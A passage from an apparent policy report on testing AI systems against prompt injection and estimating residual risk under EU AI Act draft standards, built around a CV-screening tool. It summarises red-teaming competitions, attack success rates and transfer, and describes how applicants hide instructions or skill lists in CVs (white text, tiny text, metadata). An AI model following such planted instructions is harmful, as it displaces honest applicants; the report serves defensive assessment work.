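### What a low rate means for a persistent attacker

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

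P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |

Together, the two formulas imply that a system that has resisted 300 test attacks may still have a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, which gives an attacker with 100 attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the provider would need about 5,800 trials with no successful attack. An automated attacker can run that many in about a day, but a small team of human testers cannot.

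The provider can also reduce k by limiting attempts. If the recruitment tool accepts one CV per person and vacancy, an applicant has few chances to try again on the live system, though someone with a copy of the tool can still practise on that. Such a limit may improve security more than a somewhat better filter, and an assessor can check it quickly.

### Why adaptive attackers break both formulas

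The rule of three applies only if the attacks in the test are a random sample of future attacks. Attackers break this condition by looking for whatever the tester left out. The attacks in a test may also resemble each other. If 300 CVs contain the same trick in different words and the filter recognises the trick, the test is closer to one trial than to 300.

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but attackers can learn as they go. In the competition, successes against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think that participants had discovered effective strategies and were reusing them. One template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

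Repeating a known attack is far easier than finding one. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate among the 13 models. But when the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, at least half succeeded again. For an attacker who already has a working attack, p is therefore around 50%, and at least one of three attempts would succeed almost 90% of the time.

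The formula can also overestimate the risk. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would be expected to succeed at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in 13, or 35%. The calculation is rough because participants did not spread their attempts evenly, but the gap is large. The model seems to have been easy to attack in some scenarios and very hard in others, a difference that the average success rate does not show.

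An assessor can still use the formulas to reject weak evidence. For example, a provider that cites 20 trials with no successful attack has not ruled out an attack success rate of 14%, even on the most generous assumptions.

### Public benchmarks

The best-known benchmark for image classifiers is RobustBench. It ranks models by the share of pictures they still classify correctly after a standard set of automated attacks has altered each picture within a fixed limit. On its main list for CIFAR-10, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The ETSI report on security testing describes two of these attacks, Square and FAB. All models on the list face the same attacks under the same limit, so a buyer can compare them. The ranking doesn't cover changes outside the limit.

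Prompt injection has no such natural limit, so benchmarks for agents use scenarios instead. AgentDojo places an agent in a simulated environment with tools and tests whether instructions hidden in outside data can divert it from its task. It does not cover coding agents or agents that operate a computer screen, and Dziemian and colleagues list it as not regularly updated. They argue that security benchmarks go out of date even faster than tests of ability because both attacks and defences change. A provider that reports a good AgentDojo score in late 2026 has shown mainly that its agent resists older attacks.

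### The 2025 competition

Public competitions avoid this problem for a while, because the participants invent new attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and the UK AI Security Institute ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design and results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, an agent acting as a medical clerk had to keep other patients' records confidential. Automated judges assessed the attacks, and participants could appeal to human experts.

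The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every type of scenario. Indirect attacks, hidden in material the agent read, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. When attackers tried to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones.

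The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single attempt made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had all worked before, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The results show that an attack developed against one product often works on another, so a provider's test should include attacks that worked on competitors' products.

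### The 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition, again held on Gray Swan's platform and with the UK institute among its sponsors. It was smaller, with 464 participants and 13 models, but it also covered coding agents and agents that operate a screen. All the models were vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping functions, at 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for screen agents and 2.5% for coding agents.

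Across all the models, the link between how capable a model was and how secure it was was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for example, scored about the same on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A recruitment provider that switches to a more capable model therefore can't assume that its old security results still hold.

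### System cards in 2026

On 3 August, OpenAI added prompt injection results to the system card for GPT-5.6, its report on the new model's abilities and risks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated attacker, succeeded against the version called Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against two other versions.

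According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The second figure is the one that matters for a recruitment tool that reads strangers' CVs, and it means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 25% in ten attempts and about 95% in 100.

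Anthropic's June 2026 system card reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan. The result allows a comparison with other models, but if those models are weak, even the best one may be inadequate for a particular use.

Few developers report how the success rate of attacks grows with the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one had published rates for 1 to 200 attempts. The same developer was the only one to publish results with and without its safeguards. VentureBeat also cites an outside test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by the security firm Promptfoo, in which the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could persist by continuing the conversation.

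Placed side by side, the results for indirect attacks look like a story of rapid progress.

| Source of the result | What counts as one trial | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition | A participant's session with a model | 27.1% on average |
| 2026 competition | One attempt, which in most scenarios also had to stay hidden from the user | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | One attack in OpenAI's own tests | 3.77% |
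| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol | One attack in OpenAI's own tests | 2.87% |

Models have probably improved, but the table can't show by how much. The two competitions used different attackers, scenarios and units, and OpenAI's tests differ from both. In the 2025 competition, 3.4% of all attempts, direct and indirect combined, succeeded, which is within the range for 2026. An assessor who accepted "below 5%" as a pass mark without specifying the unit would let providers choose whichever count suits them.

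### Should a standard name a benchmark or a pass mark?

The case for a fixed test seems strong. The scope clause of prEN 18282 commits the standard to "objective criteria", and few criteria are more objective than a maximum attack success rate on a named benchmark. Like other fixed rules, it would be easy to verify. It would also let buyers compare products and prevent providers from adjusting the test to suit their own.

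A benchmark named in a standard would go out of date long before the standard did. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their results every quarter, while a European standard takes years to write and revise. Providers would also train their systems on the benchmark's attacks. The organisers of both competitions expected this. In 2025 they planned a private leaderboard so that developers could not adapt their models to known attacks. In 2026 they published only 95 of the successful attacks and offered to run the full set on request.

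A benchmark can also miss the harm a particular system could cause. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in the 2026 competition, an attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out a harmful action. A recruitment tool that can only write scores would therefore do extremely well, even if a planted sentence could put an applicant at the top of the ranking.

Open criteria let the provider fit the test to the system, but they also let it choose an easy test. The clearest evidence of how easy comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but more than 10% of those that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a related model, did. A provider using Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore report an attack success rate of zero or of over 10%, depending on which set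 it chose, and truthfully describe either set as "attacks proven against a leading model".

Mougan and colleagues suggest keeping testing affordable by starting with a cheap test and moving to more demanding ones if the result is inconclusive or the risk looks higher. In their field, a model's failure on an easy test of dangerous abilities is reassuring, since the model is unlikely to manage the real task. In security testing, failing an easy test shows that the system is vulnerable to well-known attacks, and the provider can put off paying for a red team until it has fixed those weaknesses. A system that passes still needs harder tests, because it may be vulnerable to other attacks.

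This suggests that the standard should specify how providers test and report, but should not name a benchmark. It could require providers to test with attacks that the defence's developers have not seen, and with at least one attacker who knows how the defence works. It could also require them to report success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with the upper bound and a definition of each term. The provider would set the pass mark before the test and justify it by the harm a successful attack could cause.

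A minimum would still be useful. A public body could maintain a collection of known attacks separately from the standard, keep part of it secret and replace it several times a year. A provider whose system failed against more than a small share of the attacks would need a very good explanation. The collection would cost money to maintain, and providers would have to trust the body with access to their products. For a company with eight employees, using the collection would probably still be cheaper than hiring its own attackers, and assessors would have at least one result they could compare across products.

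## How residual risk is defined and estimated

A test can show that 5% of attacks on a system succeed. Article 9(5) of the AI Act concerns harm, so the provider also has to estimate how many people will attack the system and how a successful attack would harm others. prEN 18282 contains two definitions of risk, and the result depends on which one the provider uses.

### One hazard and the whole system

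The residual risk from a single hazard, such as a recruitment tool reading documents written by strangers, is the risk that remains after filters, restricted permissions and the recruiter's own reading. Overall residual risk is all of the system's remaining risks judged together. For the same tool, these include planted instructions, leaked records, discrimination and ordinary mistakes, whether or not an attacker caused them.

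The AI Act uses both terms without defining them. Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski (2025), in *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation*, found that neither the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act nor the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, acknowledges residual risk. CEN-CENELEC's draft vocabulary for the Cyber Resilience Act adds the concept, defining residual cybersecurity risk as the risk remaining after treatment.

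CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has separate clauses for evaluating the residual risk (9.3) and the overall residual risk (10). Clause 9.4, which comes between them, covers the completeness of risk control, so a provider presumably has to deal with every hazard before it evaluates the overall residual risk. That evaluation will leave out the risk from any hazard the provider failed to identify.

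### Two definitions of risk in one standard

CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 contains two definitions of risk. Clause 3.1.10 uses the AI Act's definition, which concerns harm. Clause 3.1.3 adapts its definition from the Cyber Resilience Act and concerns loss or disruption from an incident. One note to Clause 3.1.3 links the loss to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system. Another note, about harm to an organisation, is based on the information security vocabulary ISO/IEC 27000.

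The same incident can be assessed very differently depending on whose losses count, so the drafters understate the gap when they describe the definitions in other EU laws as "slightly different" from the AI Act's.

| Incident at a recruitment tool | Loss to the companies | Harm to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A CV with hidden instructions reaches the shortlist | Small: one wasted interview | Serious: someone else loses the chance of a job |
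| An attacker extracts old applications from the model | Possibly a fine and lost customers | Serious: an employer learns that an employee has been applying elsewhere |
| An attack shuts the tool down for two days | Large: contract penalties and overtime | Small: a short delay |

Ruohonen and colleagues found the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of risk in two other EU laws, both on critical infrastructure, while the GDPR concerns risks to people's rights and freedoms. They note that data breaches have often hurt companies and their brands, but people have almost always been the real victims.

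ISO/IEC 27005 gives organisations guidance on managing risks to their own information, whereas ISO 14971 is for manufacturers of medical devices and deals mainly with harm to patients and others who come into contact with the device. prEN 18228 clearly takes the same approach as ISO 14971 and uses its definition of a risk management file. Its introduction refers to the principles of product safety, and its scope clause excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". prEN 18282 takes much of its vocabulary from the ISO/IEC 27000 family, although it supports a law about harm to people.

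The choice of definition can determine whether a risk reaches the general risk management process. If the provider considers only its own losses when selecting the relevant risks under Clause 9.2 of prEN 18282, it may exclude the risk posed by the CV with hidden instructions before anyone has applied the AI Act's definition. The main text of Clause 3.1.3 doesn't specify whose loss counts, so a provider can include the applicants' losses without contradicting it. The committee could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that specifies whose loss counts.

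### An invented example

In this invented example, a recruitment tool reads 20,000 applications a year, and 100 of them contain hidden instructions. The instructions improve the applicant's ranking in 40% of those 100 cases without controls and in 5% with controls.

| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 100 |
| Success rate per attempt | 40% | 5% |
| Manipulated rankings a year, on average | 40 | 5 |
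| Chance of at least one a year | Practically 100% | About 99% |

The last row uses the formula for repeated attempts and assumes that the attempts are independent. The controls prevent 35 of 40 manipulated rankings, but at least one attempt a year is still almost certain to succeed. A provider that defined the risk as "someone manipulates a ranking this year" would therefore conclude that its controls had achieved almost nothing.

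Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that such figures diverge because a probability always refers to an event, and the Act doesn't specify which one. In the example, the probability of a manipulated ranking is 5% per attempt, 0.025% per application and about 99% per year. All three are correct, but a provider that wants to look safe will quote the second. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and recommend estimates under several interpretations. These should include the average number of successful manipulations a year, because it rises with the number of customers. A tool that reads 200,000 applications under the same conditions has the same risk per application but ten times as many victims.

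The provider also has to define what counts as a manipulated ranking. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) compared each doctored CV with a clean copy and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the screening outcome, for example by raising the score by more than 10 points out of 100. Barach used synthetic CVs and a simulated screening model, so the success rates are weak evidence about real products. The comparison with a clean copy is still worth adopting, because it avoids counting an attack as successful when the applicant would have done well anyway.

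### From a manipulated ranking to harm

Giving one applicant a better score does not yet harm another. An annex to prEN 18228 covers how hazard, risk scenario, hazardous situation and harm are related. For the recruitment tool, the chain from hazard to harm might look like this.

- Hazard: the model reads text written by applicants.
- Risk scenario: an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the model follows it.
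- Hazardous situation: an honest applicant drops from tenth place to eleventh, and the employer interviews only ten.
- Harm: the honest applicant loses the chance of the job.

Many manipulated rankings will go no further than the second step. For example, if the cheat rises from place 150 to place 90, nobody loses an interview. In the worst case, each of the five manipulated rankings pushes one honest applicant off a shortlist. If each of those applicants would have had a one in ten chance of being hired, together they would lose an average of half a job a year, compared with four jobs a year without controls.

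For the employer, the same five rankings mean five wasted interviews. At €200 each, that is €1,000 a year, compared with €8,000 without controls. The tool's provider may lose nothing, since neither the employer nor the displaced applicants are likely to find out.

Human oversight is only a partial safeguard here. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a typical process in which software ranks applicants and produces a shortlist, and recruiters make the final decision. A recruiter who reads the shortlisted CVs carefully may reject the cheat, but will not see the applicant in eleventh place. To help that applicant, the recruiter would have to remove the cheat and return to the full list.

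The severity of losing an interview is harder to estimate. According to Gasiola and colleagues, money works as a unit for damage to property but not for harm to free expression or democracy. Courts do sometimes award money for such harms. An EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. For most fundamental rights, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead of pricing them. The loss of one interview would rank below the loss of a job, and both would rank below rejection by every employer that uses the same tool.

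### How many attempts?

The invented figure of 100 attempts lies within a wide range of real estimates. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1%, which would be about 200 in 20,000. More than 90% of these injections contained no explicit instructions, only hidden material such as lists of skills or made-up experience. Counting only those with explicit instructions would leave fewer than 20.

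Other companies' figures differ widely. ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, told The Independent that it had detected hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs its new AI system scanned, which would be 2,000 of 20,000. The hiring platform Greenhouse put the figure at 1%.

| Attempts a year | Manipulated rankings without controls | With controls | Chance of at least one with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
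| 20 | 8 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 40 | 5 | 99% |
| 200 | 80 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 800 | 100 | Practically 100% |

The last row is probably too high. Barach cites experiments in which planted self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking while few others used it, but stopped helping once it became widespread. According to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, some applicants may also have submitted hidden text unknowingly because it was in a template they used.

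The wording of prEN 18282 also affects the count. A hidden list of skills contains no instructions, so it falls outside the draft's definition of prompt injection. A provider that searched only for instructions would miss these lists, which are the trick applicants use most. The draft defines model evasion as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on certain inputs, which seems broad enough to cover hidden skills. A careful provider would estimate that risk separately, because the 5% success rate for instructions may not apply to it.

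The success rate is also uncertain. If the provider derived its 5% from five successes in 100 test attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The expected number of manipulated rankings then ranges from about one every three years, at the lowest rate and 20 attempts a year, to about 226 a year, at the highest rate and 2,000 attempts a year.

Most of this spread comes from the number of attempts, which varies by a factor of 100, while the success rate varies by a factor of seven. The provider would therefore learn more by scanning a sample of its customers' past CVs for hidden text than by running another thousand test attacks. It would need to repeat the scan, because the share of affected CVs changes. Zhang and colleagues found spikes in this share in 2024 and a slight decline in the most recent year, although the number of affected CVs kept growing as people sent more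 applications.

Gasiola and colleagues point out that, on one view of probability, an event nobody has observed has a probability of zero. A provider that collects no data can then report no risk, so it may prefer not to collect any. Gasiola and colleagues mention the upper end of a confidence interval as a cautious alternative, which in the example would mean assuming 11.3% until further tests justify a lower figure.

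### Combining several risks

For the overall residual risk, the provider has to put different risks together. The simplest method is to multiply the probability of each event by its severity and add the results, which gives the expected risk:

Expected risk = P₁ × s₁ + P₂ × s₂ + P₃ × s₃ + …

Here P is the probability of an event and s is the severity of the harm it causes. The sum is correct even if the events are connected, as long as the provider does not count the same harm twice. But it requires a common unit of severity, and it is not obvious how to weigh a lost job against a leaked application.

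The sum can also make a rare disaster look minor. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an attacker extracts the files of all 20,000 applicants. On average, that affects two people a year, fewer than the five applicants whom manipulated rankings may displace, but few people would conclude that the leak matters less. Gasiola and colleagues therefore read the AI Act as requiring the assessor to judge how severe a harm would be before considering how likely it is. On this reading, the recruitment tool's provider should examine the leak closely even though its expected harm is small.

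Many providers will also want to know how likely it is that at least one thing goes wrong, or that several things go wrong at once. People often calculate this by multiplying probabilities, which is correct only if the events are independent. Suppose three ways of hiding instructions in a CV (white text, tiny text and text in the file's metadata) each have a 10% chance of working against the tool in a given year.

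| | If the three are independent | If all three use the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one works | 27% | 10% |
| Chance that all three work | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average number that work | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the right-hand column, all three tricks exploit the same weakness, a document reader that lets the model read text that no human can see. Either all three work or none does, so multiplying their probabilities makes a complete failure look a hundred times less likely than it is.

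The same error can make layers of defence look stronger than they are. If each of two filters misses 10% of attacks, multiplying the rates implies that only 1% get past both. But if the provider built both filters on the same language model, an attack that fools one will often fool the other, and the true figure may be close to 10%. Multiplying can also overstate the risk, when each defence tends to catch what the other misses. In Barach's experiment, every planted instruction that evaded the detectors was one that the attacker had left visible, so a recruiter reading the page could have noticed it.

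Grouping attacks by the weakness they exploit is better than listing them one by one. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested four types of attack on CV screening: planted instructions, invisible keywords, invented work experience and hidden changes to the job requirements. Each could appear in four places in an applicant's profile, which makes 16 combinations. A provider that entered these as 16 separate risks could describe each as minor. Removing invisible text might stop many of them at once, but invented experience in visible text would remain, because the tool would read it correctly even though it was false.

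### The objection that attackers choose

The recruitment example multiplies the number of attempts by the success rate and then considers the harm. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticises this method in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), which examines a formula used in the United States to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorists. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Cox argues that the formula leaves out connections between the three factors, that the numbers are subjective, and that the scores can't show where money for protection would do the most good.

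A simple example shows the first of these faults. Suppose that ten applicants try to manipulate the tool in the first half of the year and 1% of attempts succeed. Someone then publishes a better template, and in the second half 90 applicants try and 9% succeed. Multiplying the 100 attempts by the average of the two rates, 5%, gives five manipulated rankings. The correct figure is 8.2, because more applicants try when attempts are more likely to succeed. Duke University reports that TikTok and YouTube videos already teach applicants how to hide prompts and that free templates are available.

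Cox's deeper objection is that attackers, unlike earthquakes, may find out what the defender has prepared for and do something else. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. If the attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two because the defender will expect them, the attacks rated most likely will never happen. An attacker who is unsure which attack to choose may instead pick the one ranked first, and then even a random ranking would prove correct. On this view, the probability of an attack depends partly on what the attacker knows about the defence, so it is not a fixed property of the system.

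Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type B were about twice as likely to succeed as attacks of type A, among both skilled and unskilled attackers. But skilled attackers mostly chose A and unskilled ones mostly chose B, so overall A succeeded 46% of the time and B only 11%. A defender relying on the overall rates would protect against A, and would end up worse off if that drove the skilled attackers to B. A recruitment provider could make the same mistake if its logs contained many clumsy attempts with white text and a few expert ones through metadata.

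Cox also criticises the risk matrix, a table that sorts risks into coloured boxes by frequency and severity and is the usual substitute for exact numbers. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. Two users may also rate the same risk in opposite ways.

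A matrix might treat up to ten incidents a year as "rare" and up to ten victims per incident as "minor". Nine leaks a year with nine victims each would then get the lowest rating. Eleven leaks a year with one victim each would count as frequent and rate higher, although they would harm 11 people instead of 81. If the top frequency category began at "more than once a year", the controls that cut manipulated rankings from 40 a year to five would appear to have changed nothing, because both counts would fall in that category.

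Cox finds that a risk matrix can lead to worse-than-random decisions when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe risks tend to be rare. This pattern is common in AI systems. In the recruitment tool, for example, cheating is frequent but does limited harm, and there is a very small chance of a leak that affects everyone.

A better design helps somewhat. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a version whose boxes grow with the risk. The British government used this version in its 2020 National Risk Register. In a study with members of the public, people who used it correctly answered only 11 of 18 questions comparing risks. A matrix can help a team start a discussion, but it is a poor basis for estimating overall residual risk.

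### What a provider can still estimate

Cox's objection is stronger for some attackers than for others. Terrorist attacks are rare and depend on the decisions of a few people. Thousands of applicants, however, decide independently whether to cheat, and they leave traces that Zhang and colleagues could count. The resulting rate changes over time, but it is far better than a guess. No such rate exists for a competitor who wants to poison the tool's training data, so any exact probability in the risk file would be invented.

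One way to reduce the dependence on that number is to begin with scenarios. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) sets out a method that identifies scenarios first, then assesses consequences and vulnerability, and only then the likelihood of an attack. A provider that works in this order can discover that one customer's falsified records could distort every other customer's rankings, and can limit that influence, before estimating how likely the competitor is to try.

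Where probability matters, a range represents uncertainty better than a single figure. Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities that are compatible with what the defender knows and choosing the measure with the best worst-case result. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, so a conventional analysis would spend the whole budget on B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail. Partially protecting both targets then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting only B's target.

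The recruitment provider might face a similar choice, again with invented figures. A filter lets through 3% of known tricks and 40% of new ones. Reading only the text that is visible on the page lets through 8% of both. If 90 of 100 attempts use known tricks, the filter does slightly better, with about seven manipulated rankings against eight. If all 100 attempts use new tricks, the filter lets through 40, while the other measure still lets through eight. A provider that expects applicants to adapt should therefore read only the visible text, even though the filter does slightly better against the current mix of tricks.

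Sometimes it is enough to know whether the number of attacks exceeds a certain threshold. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* calculates this threshold for American spending after 2001 and finds that the added measures would have to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks of a given size every year to be worth their cost. Suppose the recruitment tool's controls cost €10,000 a year. At €200 per wasted interview, they pay for themselves if they prevent 50 manipulated rankings a year, which takes about 143 attempts. With only 100 attempts, a company that counts only the cost of interviews would not buy them, even though they would save three and a half jobs a year for honest applicants, at less than €3,000 each.

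A provider can also state the maximum rate at which an attack succeeds, given the applicant's method, knowledge and number of attempts. Security tests support such conditional statements directly because the testers supply the attacks themselves. CEN-CENELEC's draft vocabulary for the Cyber Resilience Act uses a similar idea, defining likelihood as the ease or difficulty for a threat scenario to become an incident. Under that definition, a system that is easy to break has a high likelihood even if nobody has attacked it yet. prEN 18282 instead refers to the probability of the incident, which also depends on how many people attempt an attack.

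The condition has to be precise. Brown and Cox object that "given that it occurs" leaves out why the attacker acts at that moment. A patient attacker waits until success is nearly certain, so their attacks succeed more often than those of someone who tries every day. In the recruitment example, "5% of attempts succeed" may hold for applicants who copy a template from the internet, but not for those who practise on a trial copy of the tool and submit a CV only once it works there. The provider should therefore estimate the two cases separately.

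A conditional statement doesn't give the probability of harm that the AI Act's definition requires. For hidden text in CVs, the provider can calculate this probability by combining the success rate with a range for the number of attempts. For the competitor who poisons training data, the provider can estimate how difficult the attack would be and how many applicants it would harm, but has no data to calculate how often anyone will try it.

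## Who accepts the remaining risk, and by what criteria

A provider that estimates attackers will manipulate five job rankings a year must still decide whether that is acceptable. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable but does not specify who judges this. The introduction to the risk management draft, prEN 18228, leaves the judgement to the provider, which "makes evaluations of the acceptability of the residual risks". The scope clause requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

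### A rule taken from medical devices

The sentence in the scope clause comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, the medical device standard. That standard covers everything from sticking plasters to pacemakers, and no single level of acceptable risk would suit both. The same is true of the draft, which has to cover both lift controls and asylum software.

A criterion is objective if two people who apply it to the same facts reach the same result. An objective criterion can still be far too lax, such as "no more than 500 manipulated rankings a year". An assessor can check whether the provider kept to its own limit, but needs some other ground for objecting to the limit.

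The rule is also weaker for AI than for medical devices. The patient who bears a device's risk usually also gets its benefit, whereas a recruitment tool benefits the employer and puts applicants at risk. Outside bodies review the riskier medical devices before sale, while most providers of systems listed in Annex III assess their own systems.

ISO 14971 has a clause on benefit–risk analysis, but no heading in prEN 18228, the draft AI standard, mentions benefits. Under the ISO 14971 clause, a manufacturer may accept a risk that fails the criteria if further reduction is not practicable and it can show that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. Clause 9.3 of prEN 18228 covers evaluating each residual risk, and the next clause, 9.4, covers checking that risk control is complete. The draft may still deal with benefits under another heading.

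The committee also seems to have lowered its ambitions. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the draft set out methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk, and that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope clause published in May no longer commits the standard to providing such methods.

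### From policy to judgement

In the contents list published by DIN, Clause 4.2.2, under management responsibilities, covers the policy for setting risk acceptance criteria. Clause 4.4 covers the criteria, with one process for individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk. The risk analysis comes later, in Clause 6. A provider that follows this order sets its criteria before it knows what the analysis will find, so it cannot adjust them to fit the results.

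The overall residual risk needs its own limit because small risks add up. If a provider accepts ten risks that each cause one dangerous failure every five years, the system will fail dangerously twice a year on average.

Clause 9.1 covers the order of risk controls, which limits the risks a provider may accept. Because Article 9(5) puts design first, the provider cannot accept a risk that a feasible design change would remove. After the measures are in place and verified (9.2), the provider evaluates each residual risk under Clause 9.3 and the overall residual risk under Clause 10. These two clauses cover the hardest judgement in the process, but together they take up at most about two pages.

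The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". A provider therefore has to find out what society values. Annex D, which is a page long and not binding, covers objective evidence for the criteria, meaning data that support the existence or truth of something. A provider could use court judgments, accident statistics, complaints or surveys. Discrimination law, for example, is good evidence that society does not accept worse treatment of women in hiring, however efficient the tool is. But no such evidence shows whether five manipulated rankings a year are too many. Because part of every criterion is a choice, a provider should record which part.

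### Four tests applied to an ambulance service

Companies and regulators use several tests of acceptable risk, which can produce different results for the same product. In an invented example, an ambulance service uses an AI tool to rank emergency messages by urgency. Some callers have learned which phrases move them up the queue, which makes other patients wait longer. When dispatchers worked alone, 30 patients a year waited dangerously long. With the tool, 12 do, two of them because someone else manipulated the ranking. The provider is considering three changes.

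- Second check: a separate program compares each ranking with the caller's answers to standard questions. It costs €40,000 a year and prevents one of the two delays.
- Purpose-built model: the provider trains and maintains its own model. This costs another €2 million a year and prevents one further delay every two years.
- No free text: the tool reads only the boxes that a dispatcher has ticked. This costs almost nothing and ends the manipulation, but the tool then overlooks five other urgent cases a year.

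Under the test "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the provider must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. English courts developed the test, and a mining case from 1949 is still the leading authority. ALARP is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose preventing one dangerous delay is worth €200,000. An ordinary comparison would reject a measure that costs €300,000 per delay prevented, but ALARP would probably require it, because the excess is not gross. The second check costs €40,000 per delay prevented, so the provider must add it. The purpose-built model costs €4 million per delay prevented, twenty times the value, so the provider can leave it out. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that some practitioners demand a greater disproportion as the risk grows.

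The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this requires the purpose-built model, because the provider can build one. It would also require the provider to remove free text if manipulation were the only risk that counted. But removing free text makes the tool worse overall, because it causes five new delays and prevents two.

If the criterion is comparison with existing systems, the tool passes without any of the changes, because it has 12 delays and the dispatchers have 30. This test is easy to explain and prevents a regulator from banning an improvement. But a tool with 29 delays would also pass, even if its provider could have prevented most of them cheaply.

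The fourth test weighs benefit against risk. The tool prevents 20 of the delays that occurred under the dispatchers and causes two new ones, so its benefit is clearly greater. The test also counts against removing free text, and it gives the provider no reason to add the second check, because the tool is worth having without it.

European medical device law combines two of these ideas by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. The second check and the purpose-built model both meet this condition, since neither makes the tool less useful.

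| Test | Second check | Purpose-built model | No free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Required | Not required | Not required |
| As far as technically feasible, read literally | Required | Required | Required only if manipulation is the only risk that counts |
| Comparison with dispatchers alone | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Benefit against risk | Not required | Not required | Not required |
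| Medical device law | Required | Required | Not required |

ALARP and the literal reading of the AI Act lead to different conclusions about the purpose-built model, which is feasible and useful but very expensive. Medical device manufacturers argued with the European Commission over the same issue more than a decade ago.

### The dispute over EN ISO 14971:2012

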